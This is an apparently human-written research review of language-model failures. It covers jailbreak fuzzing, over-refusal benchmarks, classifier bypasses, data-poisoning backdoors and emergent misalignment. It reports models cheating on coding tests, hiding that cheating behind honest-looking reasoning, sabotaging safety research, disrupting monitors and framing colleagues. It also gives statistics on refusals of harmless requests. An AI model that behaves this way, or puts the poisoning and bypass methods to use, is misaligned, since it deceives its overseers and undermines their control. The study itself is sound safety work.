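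These results compare different inputs to the same model. It is harder to establish whether a model with more formatting quirks is also less secure overall. Claude Opus 5 is a useful case. In July 2026, users noticed that a short message which seemed to introduce a missing document could make the model write the document itself. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), the post that GlitchPatch cites, describes an initial fear that the model was revealing other people's prompts, which would have been a serious privacy breach. It later concludes that the model was inventing the text, as a model might do before any training as an assistant.

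Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5* (2026), a blogger's account of 1,369 test calls, examined a closely related quirk. The model reacted to marks that have a meaning in Markdown, a simple formatting language, but not to very similar marks that have none. Ten identical requests produced replies ranging from 17 to 4,867 tokens. Without a system prompt, the model wrote an unrequested document in 7 to 10 of every 12 calls. A system prompt telling it that it was chatting with a user stopped this in all 24 calls, but calling it only a helpful assistant did not.

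The model also occasionally mixed up speakers. In one reply, it made up a user message, broke off mid-sentence and then answered the message as if a real person had sent it. This resembles the confusion that prompt injection exploits, in which a model treats text from one source as if it came from another, so it would be reasonable to suspect a security problem.

There is little sign so far that the quirk can get the model past its guardrails. A commenter on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* wrote that it could but gave no test results. Austin's Nerdy Things judged from only two probes that it was not a jailbreak. The blogger did find many cases of the opposite error, in which the model refused harmless requests. Of the 720 calls made directly to Anthropic's service, 10.7% ended in a refusal, and nearly all of these refusals came in tests with unfinished documents. The model refused one harmless title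 for a maintenance log in all 12 attempts.

Anthropic's own tests are also evidence against a simple link between this quirk and prompt injection. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". This is a company's judgement of its own product, and it compares Opus 5 only with earlier Anthropic models. If it is right, a model can misidentify where a user's message ends and still resist instructions hidden in a document better than its predecessors.

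Formatting errors can also crash the software that runs a model, and these failures are ordinary software bugs. *Token Injection*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, described how control markers in a user's text could cause errors that the software failed to handle, stopping the whole service. The problem affected several widely used programs for running models, and an attacker did not need to log in. The same markers could interrupt conversations or contaminate the text that a model was working from. This software can also garble a model's replies when no attacker is involved, but a crash of this kind gives engineers an error they can trace to particular lines of code.

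## Refusal errors and automated testing of language models

A language model doesn't crash when it breaks its safety rules, so automated testing depends on a second program to check whether each reply is a failure. That program's accuracy determines which refusal errors the tests find and how serious they look.

### A judge in place of the crash

CrowdStrike's *Exposing the Blind Spots* describes a prototype fuzzer for language models. It scores each reply and then favours the testing methods that have worked best so far. It checks replies with a set of fixed rules, a classifier trained on past attacks, and a second language model acting as a judge, whereas a conventional fuzzer looks for crashes. In CrowdStrike's own tests, the best configuration cut the target model's refusal rate from 97.1% to 68.1%, but the company doesn't report how many of the extra answers were harmful.

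A judge can also score how far an answer breaks the rules. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, published a scoring rule for this purpose. The judge model reads the forbidden request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

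where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with no useful content. A vague but relevant answer scores somewhere in between, which gives testers a measure of partial success.

### The result depends on the judge

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the choice of oracle matters. They ran eight kinds of attack on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and judged success with three oracles. A keyword check counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences scored each reply's risk, and a judge model applied the StrongREJECT rule.

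| Attack | Keyword check | Classifier | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Of the eight attacks, translation scored highest under the keyword check and lowest under the judge model. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies to the translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. If the judge model was right, fewer than 3% of the translation attacks that the keyword check counted as successful had actually succeeded.

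The judge model did not always have the strictest criteria for harm, since it labelled as harmful many fictional answers that the classifier passed as safe. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare either one's labels with independent human labels, so the disagreement doesn't show which was wrong.

A judge's mistakes matter more when each request is tried many times. Llama 2 refused all 50 requests when the team sent each one once without any attack. When they sent each unchanged request 100 times, the keyword check found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% and the judge model for 50%. An informal reading by hand found one for about 42%. Some of the flagged replies were real lapses with low elicitation probabilities, but others were incoherent and only contained words from the request. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance of raising at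 least one false alarm in 100 tries. A fuzzer that makes thousands of attempts and keeps the highest scores will therefore collect replies the judge misjudged along with real failures of the model.

Keyword checks can also mistake answers for refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) compared keyword checks with the shared verdict of two judge models. The keyword check gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges gave it 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which declines more conversationally, the keyword check gave a rate of 7.0% and the judges gave 11.5%.

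*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security for nine common pitfalls, including inaccurate labels from judge models. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained. It also found that a model's measured resistance to jailbreaks depends on which snapshot researchers test. A refusal error may therefore appear or disappear between snapshots, even if the product's name stays the same.

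### Do partial successes lead to full ones?

Security engineers can often work from a crash towards an exploit. A partly successful test of a language model would be similarly useful if building on it led to a full success more often than starting again. CrowdStrike's design relies on a similar assumption, since it favours methods that have already worked. But the company doesn't compare its tool with a version that ignores earlier scores.

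Without that comparison, the effect of extra attempts can be mistaken for progress. In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a single search of up to five successive rewrites succeeded on 16% of requests, while five separate searches succeeded on 64%. If each search had an independent 16% chance of success, at least one of the five would succeed 58% of the time, so most of the gain could have come from having more chances.

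Singhania and colleagues (2025), cited by Jordan, provide some evidence for a link. In conversations where testers tried several times in several languages, attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time if the model's first reply was a refusal, compared with 54.7% otherwise. An early lapse therefore strongly predicted a later failure. But a weak model or an easy request would produce both, even if the lapse didn't cause the failure. Part of the effect may still be causal, because Jordan also cites an experiment in which adding made-up refusals to the conversation made attacks succeed less often.

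### Mapping the failures

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) used automated testing to map where a model fails instead of looking for a single best attack. The map is a 25 × 25 grid. One axis measures how indirectly a request is worded, and the other measures how much authority its writer claims. The program picks a stored prompt at random, alters it, scores the model's reply and places the new prompt in the matching cell. If the cell already has a prompt, the program keeps only the higher-scoring one.

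Two judge models produce the score, called Alignment Deviation. For each of ten categories of harm, they label the reply safe or unsafe and give a confidence level. The reply's score is its highest category score. It therefore measures the judges' confidence that a reply is unsafe in some way, not how much damage the reply could do, so clearly improper financial advice could score higher than a borderline answer about weapons.

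| Model | Cells filled | Cells scoring above 0.5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 |

High scores cluster. They cover almost all of the explored map for Llama, while for GPT-OSS they gather in a few regions with safe cells mixed in. But the score doesn't separate mild failures from severe ones, so it can't show whether they occur near each other.

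The result for GPT-5-Mini suggests that a middling score is not always a near miss. Its scores were close to 0.5 across most of the grid, yet none exceeded 0.50 in 15,000 tests, and other search methods did no better. The published settings weight the judges' votes and their stated probabilities equally, so a reply that both judges call safe can score at most 0.50. The middling scores may therefore come from replies that were never close to being unsafe.

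Building on earlier prompts helped the program reach many more kinds of request than random sampling did, but it hardly changed the share of cells where an attack worked. For Llama, random prompts filled 33 cells, and 30 of those (91%) scored above 0.5, compared with 94% for the search that built on earlier prompts. For GPT-OSS, the figures were three of five cells (60%) and 64%. The random samples are small, and the cells they reached may have been easy ones. The finished maps also can't show whether full successes grew out of partial ones, because the program discards the lower-scoring prompt in each cell.

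Munshi and colleagues also ran shorter tests on five other models: Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Of the 625 cells, there were 296 in which no model failed, 28 in which all five failed, and 165 in which between one and four failed. These add up to 489, and the study doesn't account for the other 136.

The 296 cells are weak evidence of safety, because the runs filled less than 30% of the grid on average and may never have tested many cells. The 28 cells where all five models failed are more interesting, because fewer than one would be expected if each model's failures were scattered independently over the grid. Even if only the 193 cells where at least one model failed were vulnerable, chance would produce about eight.

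The overlap in cells between pairs of models ranged from 0.48 to 0.69, where 1 means identical sets. It was highest for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 and lowest for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4.6, two models from the same company. However, the study calculated the overlap from all the cells stored for each model, which can include safe replies. The searches also began from similar prompts, so some of the similarity may reflect where the program searched. Even so, a failure in one model is a good reason to test the same kind of request on others.

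### Over-refusal as a sign of caution

Refusals of harmless requests can look like senseless glitches. One version of Llama 2 would not explain how to blow up a balloon and called the question "not meaningful". *XSTest* (2023), a test suite for such errors, traced them to over-sensitivity to particular words and phrases.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*. They had a model write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones, then kept the versions that a panel of three other models voted safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, of which Claude 2.1 refused 73% and an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49%. They also selected about 1,000 of these that were especially difficult and compared 32 models on them and on 600 toxic prompts.

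The models that refused more toxic prompts also refused more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both tests. More recently, *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a similar correlation of 0.836. The Qwen 3.5 models, for example, scored 98% to 99% for safety but answered only 78% to 84% of harmless borderline questions.

A model that makes many over-refusal errors is less likely than others to answer a dangerous request, which is the opposite of what the crash analogy suggests. Suppose a model estimates how dangerous each request is and refuses anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful answers, but also more harmless ones. To reduce both errors, the model has to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Cui and colleagues found that newer models generally over-refused less, although later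 versions of GPT-3.5 also refused fewer toxic prompts.

Models also over-refuse more on some subjects than on others. In *SSP-Bench*, they refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination and 13.3% of those about sensitive history and politics, but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. Counting over-refusals by subject would therefore direct a company first to controversial topics, which are not necessarily the ones where a harmful answer could do the most damage.

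How models rank also depends on the test. *SSP-Bench* ranked models in much the same order as OR-Bench, but its ranking had a weak negative correlation with XSTest's, probably because XSTest has become too easy. In August 2026, the six models that Jordan screened refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which leaves very little difference to rank them by.

These benchmarks also test each prompt separately. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that they don't reveal whether a harmless change of wording can flip a model from answering to refusing. Such a flip would be a more useful anomaly than a stable over-refusal, since it shows that the model's boundary between answering and refusing is unreliable near that request. Repeating the same request rarely reveals these flips. When Jordan sent about 4,500 refused requests, none from the plainly harmful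 test sets, to the same models four more times, only 399 (about 9%) clearly got a mixture of refusals and other replies.

### Mild and dangerous requests

Under-refusals are more plausible precursors, because a model that answers one forbidden request might also answer a worse one. Jordan's tests allow a comparison across levels of severity. The figures below are the shares of requests that each model refused. For Opus 5, they include requests that Anthropic's separate classifier blocked.

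| Model | Harmless but difficult (OR-Bench) | Controversial (PHTest) | Harmful (StrongREJECT) | Harmful (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8% | 20.1% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.6% | 15.4% | 97.1% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.9% | 10.2% | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% | 8.4% | 97.4% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% | 5.8% | 94.9% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 9.9% | 4.4% | 82.1% | 71.2% |

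The six models rank in the same order on controversial requests as on the harmful ones from HarmBench, so a model that is lax about one tends to be lax about the other. But six models is a small sample, and GPT-5.6 sol's rank is uncertain because the table leaves out 146 requests that OpenAI's systems blocked across all the tests.

A single lapse on a mild request is much less informative. Every model in the table let through about 80% or more of the controversial requests, including Haiku 4.5, which refused nearly everything harmful. The useful signal is a model's lapse rate relative to other models on the same test.

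Refusal rates also vary with the subject. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) measured them in 14 categories of harm. On average, models refused about 95% of requests involving violent crime and 91% of those involving suicide and self-harm, but only 47% of requests for specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice. Models that almost always refuse to help with violence therefore often fail to refuse requests for specialised advice.

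Developers can also try to make the remaining failures milder. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI training method based on the safety of the answer, which lets the model give a partial or general reply instead of a flat refusal. The researchers graded unsafe answers on a four-level scale that combined the severity of the content with the likelihood of real harm. On malicious requests, the method produced fewer high-severity failures and more low-severity ones. A rise in mild failures may therefore mean that severe ones have become less common.

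### Why separate safeguards weaken the link

For the most dangerous subjects, a company may supplement the model's refusals with a *classifier*, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks those it labels as dangerous. It has its own training and its own errors, so the model's behaviour on mild requests provides little information about the classifier.

In Jordan's screening of Opus 5 on 7,664 prompts, the input classifier accounted for about half of the refusals, stopping 794 prompts while the model itself refused 790. On HarmBench, the classifier stopped 34.6% of requests before they reached the model. The model then refused about 91% of the rest, but only about 3% of the controversial requests that reached it. The classifier also over-refuses, since 517 of the 794 prompts it blocked came from sets labelled harmless.

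Tests that leave out blocked requests can be misleading for the same reason. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 50% of requests about indiscriminate weapons, one of the most dangerous categories, and 100% of requests in several others. However, the study excluded requests that the company's service had blocked. If the service blocked the most blatant ones, the model received only the less obvious ones. Each category also had few requests. GPT-4 Turbo's results, for example, come from 199 replies across 14 categories.

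How much protection a second safeguard adds depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the first. Suppose a model answers 10% of dangerous requests and a classifier misses 10%. If their errors are unrelated, 1% of the requests get through both, but if they fail on exactly the same requests, 10% do. Real systems seem to fall in between. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested four classifiers on harmful requests and divided the requests by whether a model had answered or refused them. In every category of harm, the classifiers together flagged refused requests at 1.13 to 1.88 times the rate of answered ones, although a second safeguard would help most with the answered ones.

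So a separate classifier weakens the link between mild and severe failures but doesn't remove it. A classifier can also have serious flaws that never show up in the model's mild lapses. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on the classifiers that guard three Anthropic models against dangerous biology requests. The attack got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful requests past them.

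### Forbidden answers of little use

An answer that breaks the rules may not help an attacker. Souly and colleagues began to suspect this when they tried to reproduce a published attack on GPT-4 with a reported success rate of 43% and found that the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

They then had five people rate 1,361 replies to requests that used 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, a check for refusal phrases overestimated harmfulness by an average of 0.48. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order to the human raters (a correlation of −0.39). The StrongREJECT judge overestimated harmfulness by only 0.01, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one.

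The team suspected that jailbreaks make models less competent as well as more willing to answer. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which would have answered without them. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to make this model's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more precisely by using questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, then used jailbreaks to make the models answer. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

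tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy.

The calculation includes only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't count as wrong answers. A model that normally gets 90% right and gets 45% right after a jailbreak has a tax of 50%.

One jailbreak reduced accuracy on mathematics questions by 92%, while others barely reduced it. There was no clear relation between how often a jailbreak overcame refusals and how much it reduced accuracy. In one case, a jailbroken model gave a detailed solution to a word problem but made a mistake in an intermediate step and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. Such a reply could easily fool a judge that looks for specific and convincing answers.

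These results mean that many reported jailbreaks were false alarms, at least in older models. They are less reassuring when an attacker can try many methods. When Souly and colleagues took the highest-scoring of the 37 jailbreaks for each forbidden request, the average score was at least 0.95 for each of the three safety-trained models they tested. This method also favours cases where the judge scored a response too high, but such mistakes are unlikely to explain averages so close to the maximum.

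Stronger models may also lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues found no such trend among three sizes of Llama 3.1, but Zhu and colleagues, at Anthropic, found a clear one among newer Claude models. Averaged over 28 jailbreaks and five sets of biology questions, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost 7.7%. The attack that evaded the biology classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

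The two studies used different attacks, which may explain much of the disagreement. Most of the jailbreaks in the Anthropic study disguise the text, and weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode it. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of phrasing each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. Their main tests used multiple-choice questions, and performance may fall more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals still fell by an average of 40%.

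The age of the evidence therefore matters to a developer deciding which under-refusals to investigate. Forbidden answers from a weak model are often both rare and useless. As models improve, a larger share of these answers will probably be good enough to use, so the same under-refusal deserves more attention than it did in 2024.

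## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's serious flaws, so nobody can work out what share of them had early warning signs. When researchers plant a fault, they can check directly whether a smaller oddity would have led a tester to it. Testers usually could not have found a planted backdoor by following up smaller oddities. Training a model to misbehave in one narrow way sometimes makes it misbehave much more widely, but the narrow fault doesn't reliably predict the broader misbehaviour.

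### Backdoors that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared, and then to pursue a harmful goal. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that describes the experiment, these backdoors could survive the usual safety training. They could even survive adversarial training, which in some cases taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

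That should worry anyone who relies on anomalies as warnings. If a model with a backdoor occasionally misbehaves without the exact trigger, those lapses are a tester's best chance of finding the backdoor, and training them away can remove the evidence without removing the backdoor. Hubinger's team fully controlled the training, though, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant one.

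### A backdoor from 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training data an outsider would need to control. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

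They detected gibberish by its *perplexity*. For a text of N tokens to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N, this is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that chose evenly among 50 tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 50. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size tested, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection.

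Without the trigger, the models wrote coherent text. Fuzzing with random text would almost never find such a trigger. If the trigger were three particular tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance of it appearing at any given position in random text would be one in 10¹⁵. A billion prompts of 1,000 tokens each would have about a 0.1% chance of containing it. If a test gives the same results whether or not a model has a backdoor, passing it is no evidence that the backdoor is absent.

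The team also looked for milder reactions to strings that resembled a trigger. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger, and found that it rarely reacted to similar strings. Image classifiers are easier to test in this respect because their errors on random noise are often close to the errors an attacker would look for.

### From gibberish to dangerous answers

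Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because a model trained only to predict text can already produce it. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers is harder to measure at that stage, since the model must learn to refuse before a trigger can stop it from refusing. But gibberish is of little use to an attacker, except for disrupting a service.

The result partly extends to dangerous behaviour. The team also tested *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model kept refusing, and its scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed. A similar experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same pattern.

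But in those experiments the attacker controlled some of the fine-tuning data, which is probably harder than putting documents on the public web. Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 web documents could make a finished assistant dangerous. They also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic safety training, or whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

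### Poisoned data that seems to do nothing

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can also make a backdoor stronger. In one experiment, they told the small model Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that all contained the same trigger. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone still answered every question in English. When the team added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for prompts without the trigger, the copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if they contained the trigger, and none if they didn't.

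The same thing happened with other behaviours. The last column gives the rate without the trigger for the model trained on the mixture.

| Behaviour | Poisoned data alone | Clean data added | Clean data added, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% | Rare |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
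| Misreading marked digits (image classifier) | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

"Misaligned" here means acting against the interests or intentions of the people the model serves. The original model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, so a developer who tested the poisoned data alone would have seen very little change.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with the unwanted behaviour. Training tends to link the behaviour to the task, and it then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task rule out that link and leave the trigger as the explanation. The share of the behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

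L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean ones.

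The control experiments fit this account. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and neither did mixing them with general instructions instead of clean lists. The formula doesn't explain why a second small model learned to answer in German from poisoned lists alone once there were about 50,000 of them.

In the misalignment experiment, a prompt that resembled the trigger produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the original model. This was a partial warning, but to notice it, a tester would have had to try similar prompts and then distinguish a rise of a few percentage points from chance.

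Inspecting the data may not help either. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data to make a small research model misaligned. After enough attempts, the data passed a screening program similar to one Anthropic uses. Anthropic had already warned that filtering may not be enough, even in principle, to stop one model from passing unwanted traits to another through its outputs.

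### A narrow fault that came with a broad one

Betley and colleagues (2025) found something very different in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, including some about harming people and taking over the world. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions selected for their interesting answers, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

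Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and self-preservation. Any fine-tuning can weaken safety training, so they also trained a control copy of each model on secure code. One unfinished sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The control copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

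GPT-4o again became more misaligned, by 13.4 percentage points on this test. But of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became broadly misaligned in both training runs, and three others did in one. A developer who treated insecure code as a warning of broad misalignment would have been wrong most of the time.

That proportion is not a general base rate, because reported rates depend on the training data, the model and the training method, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned on the same test. Advice that endangers patients is already close to the test's questions about harm, which makes this result less surprising. Researchers at Imperial College London also found higher rates with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports than with insecure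 code, as Quanta Magazine (2025) reported.

### Whether the narrow fault came first

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training to see when broad misalignment appeared. In the seven runs where insecure code led to broad misalignment, the last copy without statistically significant misalignment had already learned an average of 93% of the coding task. The narrow fault therefore usually came first, although a small amount of broad misalignment could have been present earlier without reaching significance.

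The narrow fault was still a poor predictor of what would follow. Over the course of training, progress on the coding task had almost no correlation with broad misalignment (0.07 on average). The order in which the two appeared also varied. In two runs, models became less truthful when they had learned no more than 6% of the coding task. With medical advice, broad misalignment appeared about 39% of the way through on average, so stopping training before then would have meant giving up much of the task.

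Stopping training early often left a model that wrote insecure code but showed no detectable broad misalignment, so the first fault is not simply a milder form of the second. A shared cause is a better explanation, because the same training examples can produce both. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that general misalignment fits the training examples better than a narrow version does and is harder to disturb. A model could learn the narrow version only with an added penalty during training. This helps explain why training on a narrow fault can produce broad misalignment, but it does not easily explain why some models learned the coding task long before they became broadly misaligned.

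Training data may give better warning of misbehaviour than the model's own behaviour does. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which kinds of misbehaviour would increase after fine-tuning. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of their test cases. Language models that read a sample of the data and guessed had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A system that combined four signals reached 0.80. It relied mainly on how broadly the data seemed to push a model towards misbehaviour, while the model's rate of misaligned answers before fine-tuning was only a weak signal. These results come from multiple-choice questions and may not carry over fully to open conversation.

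Activity inside a model may also help predict misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. A user who sees only the replies cannot observe this activity.

### Cheating on coding tests

Training on insecure code is an artificial starting point because the researchers supplied the bad examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a narrow fault develop through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for results. Their models learned to pass coding tests by cheating, and then misbehaved on unrelated tests. The researcher Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours that one such model attempted sabotage when Anthropic used it for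 safety research in a real codebase.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. In one version, they told the models how to cheat and asked them not to. All four learned to cheat anyway under most training settings. In another, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the cheats. Only the two Olmo models then learned to cheat, and they trained each of those models twice.

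| Model | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

The figures are rates of misaligned behaviour. As a control, the researchers gave each model the same training with the cheats disabled. The increase in framing a colleague was significant for both Olmo models. The overall increase in misaligned behaviour was clear for the larger model but less clear for the smaller one, whose control copy had also become slightly more misaligned.

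These experiments give little support to the idea that cheating comes before wider misconduct. In all but one run, Golechha and colleagues tested for wider misconduct only once, soon after cheating peaked, so most of the results show only that the two occurred together. Two of the four models became more misaligned after training on the documents, before they had any chance to cheat. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, never learned to cheat in that version of the experiment. When the researchers combined the documents with instructions on how to cheat, the model learned to cheat, but its overall rate of misconduct fell. MacDiarmid's team, by contrast, had found no increase in misalignment from the documents alone.

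In their replication, Golechha and colleagues also replaced the original judges, which sometimes labelled gibberish or confused answers from smaller models as misaligned. These errors would have created a false link between odd outputs and serious misconduct. The new, stricter judge counted only clear signs of malice, deception or power-seeking.

Cheating can also become harder to notice. The researchers sometimes added a penalty for straying too far from the original model. In some of these runs, the model wrote out reasoning about how to solve the problem honestly and then cheated. A developer who read only the reasoning would have missed the cheating.

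### Faults that nobody planted

Planted faults prove that a model can have a serious flaw and still behave normally in ordinary tests. They can't show how many accidental flaws stay hidden in this way, because researchers choose which faults to plant. Backdoors are particularly hard to detect because attackers design them to stay hidden, so accidental flaws may cause visible misbehaviour more often.

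Hidden flaws could still arise by accident, and Clarke and colleagues describe a plausible route. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. If, for example, the model that supplies the legal answers has an unwanted trait, its outputs could act as the poisoned data and the other models' outputs as the clean data. The new model might then show the trait only on legal questions, and tests on other subjects would miss it. Nobody has yet shown this happening in a commercial system.

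Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Training on a single narrow subject leaves unusually clear traces in a model's internal activity, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of these traces. A detector that works well on planted faults could therefore do much worse on a normally trained model.

Repairs raise a similar problem. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers tried to remove emergent misalignment by adding harmless data or training the model further on good answers. The models then behaved well on ordinary prompts but remained misaligned on prompts that resembled the original training data. A developer who found the misbehaviour by accident and applied one of these repairs could easily conclude it had worked.

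## Discovery histories: odd outputs that led to exploits

First-hand accounts of real discoveries are the best evidence of how people come across accidental faults, because planted faults can't show this. In one well-documented case, a strange reply from ChatGPT led researchers to thousands of passages from its training data. Other people had seen similar behaviour and thought it was only a curiosity.

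### A strange reply in July 2023

On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind was working on an unrelated paper when he noticed that ChatGPT sometimes behaved very oddly if a prompt repeated a word several times in a row. For almost three weeks, his team did not understand what this meant.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) describe a behaviour they call *divergence*. GPT-3.5 Turbo would repeat a word up to several hundred times, then switch to unrelated text. Much of that text was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied word for word from the model's training data.

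Nobody could tell copied text from nonsense by reading the output. On 31 July the team compared the output with the Pile, a public collection of text they had used in earlier research, and found long passages in common. They later assembled nine terabytes of public training text to search, and counted a passage as copied only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched. News articles written after that text was collected shared no more than 25 tokens in a row with it, apart from quotations, and the team doubled that figure to be safe.

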